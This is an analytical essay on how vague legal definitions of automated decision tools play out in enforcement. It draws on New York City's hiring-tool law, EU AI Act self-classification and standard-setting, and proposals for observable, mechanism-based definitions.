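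The inspector should first check that the version number in the vendor's test report matches the version the employer is using. In the hiring case they differ because the employer retrained the tool, so the vendor's 92% figure describes a model the employer no longer uses.

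## New York City's hiring law: a definition tested by enforcement

New York City has regulated tools like the vendor's since July 2023, more than four years before the AI Act's high-risk duties are due to start. Employers, auditors and a city agency have had to use the law's definition, and researchers have studied how they have done so.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that helps employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in a set of published answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023),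 that the vendor has none of these duties. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how the tool treats different sexes and ethnic groups. In the earlier example, the retrained tool selected 6% of the 200 women and 14% of the 200 men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.43. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, any ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 would require the employer to publish the ratio but not to stop using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

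### How "substantially assist" became three situations

The law covers computational processes that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, which an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to CIO Dive, DCWP published draft rules to explain this definition in September 2022, revised them that December and held two public hearings. It issued the final version in April 2023.

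*Auditing Work* (2024) analyses the 46 comments from the last round of consultation. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry asked DCWP to keep it. DCWP kept it and limited the whole phrase to three situations, which *Null Compliance* (2024) quotes. The law applies if the employer:

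1. relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factors;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

In ordinary English, a score that counts for a third of the result substantially assists the decision. Under the rule, it may not.

The definition also requires the software to produce a prediction or classification and to work out which inputs matter and how much. *Auditing Work* reads this as restricting the law to deep learning. That seems too narrow, since logistic regression also learns the weights of its inputs from data. New York's wording may therefore cover a scoring formula that could escape the AI Act. It excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if they chose those weights to discriminate.

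### The weights in the hiring case

Suppose the job is in a New York office, and the employer ranks the 40 shortlisted applicants by combining the tool's score with a work test and an interview. Whether the second situation applies depends on how much weight the employer gives each of the three.

| Tool | Work test | Interview | Does the second situation apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes, the score has the largest weight |
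| 33% | 34% | 33% | No, the work test has the largest weight |
| 50% | 50% | none | No, the score only ties for first place |

This part of the rule is precise enough that two inspectors with these figures would always give the same answers, but an employer can avoid it with little effect on applicants' scores. For example, an applicant with 80 from the tool, 60 on the test and 70 in the interview gets 71 points under the first set of weights and 69.9 under the second. The third row is even odder, because the rule exempts a score that counts for half the result but covers one that counts for 40%.

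A score's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence. Suppose the tool's scores for the 40 applicants range from 60 to 95, while nearly everyone gets between 68 and 72 on the test and in the interview. If each criterion has a weight of 33%, the tool's score can change an applicant's total by almost 12 points, while the other two can each change it by less than 1.5 points. The tool therefore determines most of the ranking, but an inspector who reads "weighted" literally would find no violation.

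At many employers, a recruiter looks at the score along with everything else, without written weights. An inspector then has to rely on the employer's account of how much the score mattered. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical models and have different legal duties because they describe their internal processes differently.

All of this concerns the 40 applicants on the shortlist. The employer had already rejected the other 360 on the score alone, and DCWP counts screening at any point in the hiring process as an employment decision. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes the lawyer K.C. Halm on a very similar case, in which a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to review. Halm said the employer has then arguably relied solely on the tool's output. By that reasoning, the first situation applies to the 360 rejections, and the law would still cover the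 employer if it changed the later weights to 33, 34 and 33.

The employer could reply that it did consider other factors, because the application form asked about a driving licence and a work permit, which lawyers call knockout questions. But if all 400 applicants passed them, the answers can't explain why 360 were rejected. The recruiter's two changes don't fall under the third situation, in which the tool overrules a person, because here the recruiter overruled the tool.

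### Lawyers' accounts of abandoned audits

Unlike Halm, several employers concluded that the law didn't cover their tools. Paul White, who audits employers' workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black in 2023 that several clients had put their audits aside once the final rules came out. The clients said people were involved enough in their decisions that the law didn't apply to the tool. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, had heard from organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative". Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, thought many companies were reasonable in taking that position, but he also said that human recruiters often don't review all of the lowest-ranked applications.

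Those two remarks are hard to reconcile. If nobody reads the bottom of the list, the score may be the only reason those applicants were rejected, whatever happens to the applicants at the top. Nobody published the companies' reasoning, so we can't tell how many had considered the screening stage.

These second-hand accounts come from a few advisers and don't include a count of clients, but they do show that some employers read the rule closely and changed their plans because of it. Other employers discussed taking New York jobs out of their AI screening, and some may have decided that "publishing" an audit meant showing it only to candidates. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the lawyer Michael Schulman describes employers that gave up AI hiring tools. Those employers would also be complying with the law without having an audit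 to publish.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In the first months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* acted as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The paper gives seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing, and they have very different legal consequences, so the findings don't establish that 95% of the employers were breaking the law.

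| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it was wrong |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It had an audit and decided not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
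| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The paper calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't, because they don't know which tools the law covers. Of the 373 employers with no report, anywhere from none to all could be in breach.

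Low fines may be part of the reason some employers published no audit. The paper calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result therefore had a reason to withhold the audit and risk the fine. That might also explain why nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, although good tools would produce the same pattern.

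### What auditors said

*Auditing Work* reports on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, held between July and December 2023. They mostly liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One participant said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and another called the law "too open for interpretation" about which systems it covers. Participants who knew about the drafting said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. For many auditors, the first obstacle was clients asking whether an audit was worth the money.

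Auditors earn more when a law covers more tools, and some of the paper's authors had sent comments to DCWP as members of civil society groups. But their account of the definition agrees with what the employers' lawyers, who had the opposite interest, told Fleischer-Black.

Even after a client agreed to an audit, auditors had trouble with the data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually has the data, and some vendors refused to release it or cited non-disclosure agreements. DCWP set few requirements for choosing the data, and one auditor said it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results". DCWP forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, but interviewees said this still happened, often based on names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

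The participants also disagreed about who could be an auditor. Some thought they could advise a client on how to fix a tool and still audit it independently, while others thought they couldn't do both. Some early audits came from another department of the employer using the tool. DCWP's answers rule out auditors who work for that employer, so an inspector could have rejected those audits by checking who employed the auditor.

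### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analyzed every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. New York has no central register, and some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so an inspector who looked later could not compare the two.

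About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Tracking software may only store applications, so we can't assume the other 96% use tools the law covers.

Missing data can change an audit's result. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. But suppose another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank and none of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's rate was really 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio was 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing demographic data, they found that the tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule.

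They also criticise metrics that don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores people, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, but our employer reads only the top 40 of 400 applications. Suppose 96 of the 200 women and 104 of the 200 men scored above the median. The published ratio would be 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92, while the ratio for the people who reached the recruiter would still be 0.43. The auditor would have followed the rules, and a rejected applicant who read the summary would probably think the tool was fair.

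Small samples can also make the ratios unreliable. According to Fleischer-Black, Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications and had no ratio below 0.9. The Hartford, an insurer, audited two jobs with about 140 applications each, and some of its ratios were below 0.8. Its audit warned that such ratios could be "volatile or meaningless".

### One problem or 17

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 on 2 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

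The disagreement between the two public inspectors has nothing to do with "substantially assist". Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists of companies that had already published audits. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that has carried out audits under the law.) The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. A company that had decided its tool was out of scope would have published nothing, so it couldn't have been in the sample.

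The figures don't give an exact agreement rate, because one company can have several violations. Suppose the 17 violations were all at different companies, and DCWP's single case was among them. The two reviewers would then agree on 16 of the 32 companies. Chance would produce agreement on about 47%, so kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance. Agreement would be higher if the violations were concentrated in a few companies.

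Vague requirements could have contributed to this, since people disagree about what makes an auditor independent. But DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found DCWP hadn't used its formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. These lapses are a simpler explanation, because reviewers who skip such steps can miss violations even when the rules are clear.

The Comptroller also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints in the whole period. Even with a working helpline, few applicants could have made a good complaint, because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool. Applicants have no way of knowing these details if the employer has decided it owes no notice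 and sends only a standard rejection email.

### DCWP's reply, and its approach in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that waits for complaints, and whose helpline loses most of them, would have little evidence either way.

The second point has more support. Six months earlier, Commissioner Mayuga had told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The previous administration had given the agency no new resources for the law, and she described its approach as "education-first".

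According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints better, get help from the technology office, and hold more interviews and tool demonstrations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some.

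Sources disagree about what DCWP is allowed to do. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempts it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but the passage mostly concerns consumer protection cases.

Since that exchange, the agency has gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new head, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) described a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws against technology companies. The following month, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to make an inventory of their automated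 hiring tools. That advice isn't evidence of a prosecution, and the agency has other priorities, including junk fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### What the definition caused and what enforcement caused

Critics often treat the law's poor results as one failure, but the evidence points to several causes.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Employers put audits aside because people were involved in decisions | The definition |
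| The law covers a tool at one employer and not at another | The definition |
| DCWP missed problems in audits it had reviewed | Enforcement |
| Complaints didn't reach DCWP | Enforcement |
| An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.43 | The law has no minimum ratio |
| Most employers published nothing | Unknown |

The timing supports the first row. Fleischer-Black reported in September 2023, two months into enforcement, that White's clients had put their audits aside after the April rules. They couldn't yet have known how little DCWP would do to enforce the law. Columbia News Service reported that the city had still brought no enforcement actions by September 2024. This weak enforcement probably made it easier for employers to keep a doubtful reading of the rule later on, because nobody asked them to defend it.

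Better enforcement would help with some employers but not others. If an employer has people read every application and gives the score a weight of 33% against 34% for the work test, even a perfect inspector would have to conclude that the law doesn't apply, and only a different definition would change that. The law probably already covers the employer in the hiring case because of the 360 rejections, so enforcing it there would take an inspector who asks how the employer chose the 40.

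To find out which kind of employer is more common, someone would have to sample the employers that have published nothing, a group nobody has examined. DCWP could choose 50 of them, ask each for its screening procedure and weights, and have two reviewers apply the three situations separately. The reviewers' disagreements would show how much the wording leaves to interpretation, and the cases where both found a covered tool without an audit would show how much enforcement had missed. In 2025 DCWP declined to look for violations this way, and its new leadership has not yet had to respond to the same recommendation.

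## Who gains when a definition is vague

Many New York employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law covered them, and the city rarely questioned their decisions. Critics of the AI Act expect something similar in Europe. They argue that vague definitions favour regulated companies, which interpret the words first, hold most of the evidence and help to write the standards. Defenders of open-ended terms reply that vagueness also lets regulators apply the law to more cases and can make companies more careful.

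### The company classifies its own system

A provider decides whether its system is high-risk, including whether it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption, and that decision stands until somebody overturns it. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, describe public authorities as "twice-removed" from much of the compliance work. The authorities have no duty to check a high-risk system before it goes on sale, and step in when they have grounds to suspect a breach.

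An authority can overturn a classification only if it knows the system exists, has enough reason to open an evaluation, and has staff who can carry one out. A complaint could provide the reason, since anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. But employers have to tell applicants about a hiring tool only if it is high-risk, so a vendor that wrongly classifies its tool as not high-risk also removes the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

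### The company describes the purpose

A vendor can write that its software "organises applications" even if customers use it to rank people. To show that ranking is the real purpose, an authority needs evidence that contradicts the description, such as an advertisement, a recorded sales demonstration or a default setting that sorts candidates by score.

A misleadingly narrow description of its software is probably the easiest of the company's answers to overturn. A vendor of ranking software has to tell customers that the software ranks candidates, so such a description would lose it sales. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant would lose fewer, because recruiters can discover for themselves that the assistant can do this too.

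### The company keeps the records

Missing records can hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its staff had properly reviewed the drivers' cases. If the drivers had been required to prove that the review was a formality, the missing records would have helped Uber.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system complies when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a missing test report counts against the provider. But an authority that wants to reclassify a system has to make the case itself. If the vendor never recorded how its tool selects "relevant" jobs from a CV, the authority would have to find out by testing the tool.

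### What Smuha and Yeung object to

Smuha and Yeung are legal scholars who worked with the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI ethics before it proposed the AI Act. They object that the Act leaves too much interpretation to the companies it regulates, though they accept that every rule needs some.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires a provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". The vendor of a hiring tool might accept that the tool underrates 2% of qualified applicants. Those applicants bear the risk and might disagree, but they take no part in the judgment.

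Article 9(3) adds another difficulty because it limits the risks in question to those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose the tool underrates people with unusual careers and the provider can't fix this. Smuha and Yeung explain that the provider could read the article as permission to ignore the risk. On the other reading, the provider can't lawfully sell the system if that risk is unacceptable. The provider chooses between these readings before any authority does.

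Regulatory scholars use the term "meta-regulation" for this approach, in which the law sets broad objectives and requires companies to build internal systems to meet them. The approach is sensible because a company usually understands its own product better than an inspector does, and one detailed procedure wouldn't suit both a hiring tool and a surgical robot. But Smuha and Yeung cite several studies in which products certified by their own manufacturers were considerably more likely to fall short of the certified standard. Nobody can make that comparison for hiring tools under the Act yet, because vendors don't have to certify them until December 2027.

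Part of the criticism is now dated. Smuha and Yeung contrasted the Act with the GDPR, under which public regulators publish draft guidance and invite comments. The Commission has since published the non-binding guidelines discussed earlier, some of them in draft, and a company that departs from these now has to explain why.

### Who sits on the standards committee

Harmonised standards should replace some of the Act's vague requirements with definite ones, so the people who write them will settle questions legislators left open. The Ada Lovelace Institute predicted in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that standards were unlikely to answer the hard legal and political questions. Most of the experts it consulted also saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required and industry's dominance.

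CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21 and don't publish its membership. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and identified 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
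| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee members counted. The count missed members who don't mention the committee online, and the group couldn't confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. The Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and defended this as a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

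A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture, telling the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This figure came from a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), 146 of 195 eligible participants replied, and the sample may not be representative.

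If 74 of the 146 respondents were from outside industry, they would be a bare majority of the replies, but their share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on who the 49 who didn't reply were. Both counts could also be right if the questionnaire counted consultants as independent. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures, people who don't work directly for a company make up 62%. But a consultant may have a technology company as a client, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

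Membership is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. National delegations cast the votes, and a multinational can join several of them through its local offices. The corporate share of the national AI committees was 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests have no vote.

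In an annex to the Commission's letter, CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a newsletter and a LinkedIn group. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body, but working documents remain confidential. Some of the four funded organisations also have real responsibilities. The small business group, for example, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

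The large companies haven't always won, either. One committee expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality management standard. The Commission found it unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation instead of risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee wrote a separate standard, and national members voted down its first public draft, which attracted 1,288 comments. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on the new standard by more than a year, and legislators later gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that companies wanted the delay.

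An inspector has to rebut the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. A member state or the European Parliament can instead object to the standard itself, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A weak standard is easier to stop before it is cited. The Commission's checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in a trial and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

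The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) called for more openness but found no maladministration, and it concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about who dominates the committee without a list of members and their employers.

### When courts accept a company's procedures as compliance

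A company's interpretation can also become the court's. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what the law means. It runs as follows:

1. A legislature passes an ambiguous law.
2. Companies respond with visible structures, such as policies, compliance offices and complaints procedures.
3. The structures spread until most people regard them as normal good practice.
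4. Lawyers present them to judges as evidence of compliance.
5. Judges accept them without asking whether they work.

Edelman's evidence comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but US equal employment statutes don't explicitly require any particular internal structure. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the following 35 years. It recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them. Judges deferred when they inferred that there was no discrimination without examining whether the structures were adequate. Over time, judges more often treated structures as relevant and more often deferred to them.

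Judges deferred more often in cases about an employer's intent than in cases about a hostile workplace, even though the Supreme Court had made complaints procedures relevant to the hostile workplace cases. This is probably because judges can't observe intent, so they look for some outward sign of it.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study which side won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to the employers' structures. The effect was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more, so sympathy for business doesn't explain it well.

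These are correlations, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned its complaints procedure only to support the result. Some employers with good procedures may also have deserved to win. But the 2015 paper reviews separate evidence that many common structures, such as diversity training and diversity evaluations, did little for women and minorities. Agreements with a federal agency that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minority managers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law (2019)*, a review of Edelman's later book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might become effective. Those agreements suggest that one condition is having somebody outside the company hold it to a result.

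The AI Act is open to the same problem, because 40 of its 87 requirements for high-risk systems concern processes. A judge who can't tell whether a recruiter really reviewed 40 files may find a written oversight policy and a training certificate reassuring. The EU has one safeguard that the American courts lacked. A public body must review a harmonised standard before companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. An ordinary company policy gets no such review, so a court has less reason to defer to it.

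### What open-ended terms can reach

A vague term in a law can let regulators act on technology that lawmakers could not have listed when they wrote it. In 1938 the US Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. In 1994 it limited "unfair" to practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and whose benefits don't outweigh the harm. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

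European courts have used open wording in a similar way. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. A narrower definition, such as "the final approval or refusal of a loan", would have left open the gap in the applicant's protection that the German court had identified.

Precise rules also have gaps, as Smuha and Yeung acknowledge. They criticise the Act's list of high-risk uses for covering both too much and too little. They also call its computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk "rather arbitrary", because models below it can pose such risks too. Companies can also design around a numerical threshold more easily than around a vague term such as "unfair".

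A word broad enough to cover new conduct may be too vague for a company to know what it must do. The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it didn't specify what the company had to do. An auditor checking compliance with the order would also have struggled to tell what it required.

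### Uncertainty can make companies careful or careless

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that companies unsure of what the law requires may do either more or less than it requires. Extra care lowers their risk of a penalty, which encourages them to do more. But the chance of escaping punishment also gives them a reason to do less.

Suppose a vendor can choose between basic and thorough bias testing, and the fine for inadequate testing is €1 million.

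| | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Chance that an inspector finds it inadequate | 10% | 2% |
| Expected total if the authority inspects every vendor | €120,000 | €80,000 |
| Expected total if it inspects one vendor in 20 | €25,000 | €61,000 |

The definition is equally vague in both rows, but the vendor's cheaper option depends on the chance of inspection. If inspection is certain, the vendor saves money by testing thoroughly, even if a court would have accepted the basic test. If inspection is rare, the vendor saves money by running only the basic test and accepting the risk. With these figures, thorough testing is cheaper only if the chance of inspection is above 50%.

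In New York, some employers put their audits aside, while others reportedly gave up AI hiring tools altogether. Applicants don't always gain when an employer gives up a tool, because the recruiter who replaces it may be just as biased and harder to audit.

### Large and small companies

Large companies gain more from a vague definition than small ones do. If a legal opinion on an unclear definition costs €30,000, that is 6% of sales for a vendor that sells €500,000 and 0.06% for one that sells €50 million. Smuha and Yeung note that large technology companies can afford "an army of lawyers and consultants". Large companies can also bring their internal policies to a standards committee, and complying is cheaper for them if the standard ends up resembling those policies.

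The GDPR provides some evidence on company size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most.

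The study supports the claim that large companies can gain from regulation, but it is weak evidence about vagueness because it measured the effect of the whole law, including duties that were fairly clear. Small suppliers might have lost customers under a precise law too. To isolate the effect of vagueness, researchers would need to compare similar companies under clear and unclear versions of the same duty.

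### What decides who gains

The same words can favour the company in one country and the authority in another, depending on five conditions.

| Condition | The company gains when | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The authority has to prove the disputed point | The provider must demonstrate compliance, but the authority must make the case for reclassifying a system |
| Access to records | Only the company has them, or nobody kept them | Authorities have strong powers over documents and data, and weaker ones over source code |
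| Staff and expertise | Nobody at the authority can test the system | Varies by country, and some authorities were late to start |
| Penalties | The expected fine is lower than the cost of complying | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking the high-risk rules |
| Speed of courts | The company can keep using its own reading for years | No rulings yet on the high-risk rules |

Staff and expertise probably matter most, because the other conditions have little effect if nobody opens a case. A fine of €15 million doesn't deter a vendor that expects no inspection. Courts are the slowest remedy. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and the SCHUFA judgment came in December 2023, a period in which a hiring vendor could release dozens of versions of its product.

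One version of the hiring tool produces summaries with the line "relevant experience: 6 years". The vendor calls this a preparatory task and registers an exemption. An authority with two capable analysts could run 50 invented CVs through the tool, changing one job title at a time, and find out within days how it decides which jobs are relevant. If the tool gives a hospital receptionist no credit towards a hotel reception job, the analysts have good evidence that it evaluates candidates against the post. An authority without such staff would have to rely on the vendor's description.

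## Rewriting the definitions around observable facts

An authority without analysts has to rely on a vendor's description, partly because it can't look up whether software "materially influences" a decision. Legislators could instead use mechanism-based definitions, which name an observable property, action or change rather than an evaluative label such as "substantial" or "effective". For example, an inspector can check whether software "sorts applicants by a figure it calculates" by watching the screen.

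### What precision costs

Legal scholars have long debated this choice between rules and standards. A "standard" here is a broad legal norm, not a technical document from CEN or ISO. "Keep logs for six months" is a rule, while "keep logs for an appropriate period" is a standard.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule usually takes more work to write, because the legislature has to work out what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to use, because each company has to predict what a court would decide, and the court has to work out what the law requires afterwards. Companies are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

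Precision is therefore worth most in definitions that people apply often. Suppose a precise definition costs €3 million more to research and negotiate, but saves €2,000 in legal advice and inspectors' time whenever someone applies it. It pays for itself after 1,500 uses. Precision would be a good investment for recruitment software, because thousands of vendors and employers may need to know whether it is high-risk, but a poor one for a product that only two companies make.

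Kaplow's later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is added. A legislature can write a crude rule in advance, and courts can build a detailed test over 20 years of cases. The AI Act is somewhere in between. Legislators adopted broad words in 2024, and the Commission has been adding detail through guidelines before the high-risk duties apply. Companies can plan around late detail as long as they have it before they must act.

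### Detailed rules that inspectors applied inconsistently

More precise wording isn't always needed for inspectors to agree. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write in *The Politics of Legalism* that they expected such vague wording to produce unreliable ratings. They then sent an independent rater into a sample of about 50 homes alongside the government's inspection team, and the rater and the team did not discuss their ratings. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Even on "homelike environment", the rater and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

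American inspectors had far more detailed rules, and in most states they checked more than 1,000 of them. In three American studies, two teams inspected the same homes. Their agreement on which breaches to cite was 8%, 25% and 58%.

These figures overstate the difference. The Australian coefficient compares total scores, which can match even if two inspectors fault a home for different things. The American percentages count only breaches, so they leave out cases where both teams found nothing wrong. In the studies with the two lowest figures, the teams also visited at different times. 93% of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the new standards, so some of the consistency may have come from training.

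But Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 103 inspections, which helped them explain the American results. Inspectors couldn't keep 1,000 rules in mind, so they forgot some and cited familiar ones repeatedly. Many decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. One team found dietary problems so serious that it wanted to leave them to a specialist, so it marked the home as meeting every dietary rule. Each extra rule gave inspectors more discretion over what to cite.

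Legislators who want observable definitions should write only a few, for the questions that come up most often, because an Annex III with 600 precisely described software functions could be harder to apply than the present list.

### A trial redraft

The redrafts below are illustrations, and we chose their numbers to show how such a test would work. Legislators would need evidence before adopting any of them.

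| Term | Present test | Observable replacement | Evidence required | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Has "varying levels of autonomy" | It rejects, pays, sends or deletes without a person approving that item first | Permission settings, action log | Have someone click "approve" without reading |
| High-risk (recruitment only) | Intended for recruitment, unless an exemption applies | It scores or hides applications, or shows a calculated figure that users can sort by | Sample outputs, live demonstration | Let customers export the figures and sort them in a spreadsheet |
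| Deployer | Uses the system "under its authority" | It approved the system's use on these people, or sent the resulting decision in its own name | Purchase approval, instructions, rejection emails | Pay an agency to do both |
| Substantial modification | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Compared with the version first assessed, it changes the result for over 5% of a fixed test set, or any group's selection rate by over 2 percentage points | Both versions, test set, results | Choose a test set on which the versions agree |
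| Human oversight | People can "effectively" oversee it | A person opened every rejected file, and reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors | File-opening logs, test results | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |

California's rules on what a reviewer must know and do already come close to this kind of wording. The last column matters as much as the others because a company will read a precise definition with its own product in mind. A New York employer, for example, can weight the score just below the work test, at 33% and 34%.

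### The redrafts in the hiring case

Whether the tool is autonomous now depends on how the 360 rejections were sent. It is autonomous if the software sent the emails by itself. It is also autonomous if the recruiter pressed one button marked "reject remaining applicants", because nobody approved each rejection. In that case the log would show 360 rejections in the same second, so two inspectors who read it should reach the same conclusion.

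However, if this redraft replaced "autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system, the definition would exclude many scoring tools, because a tool that only scores people takes none of the listed actions. The redraft would work better as a trigger for stricter oversight duties.

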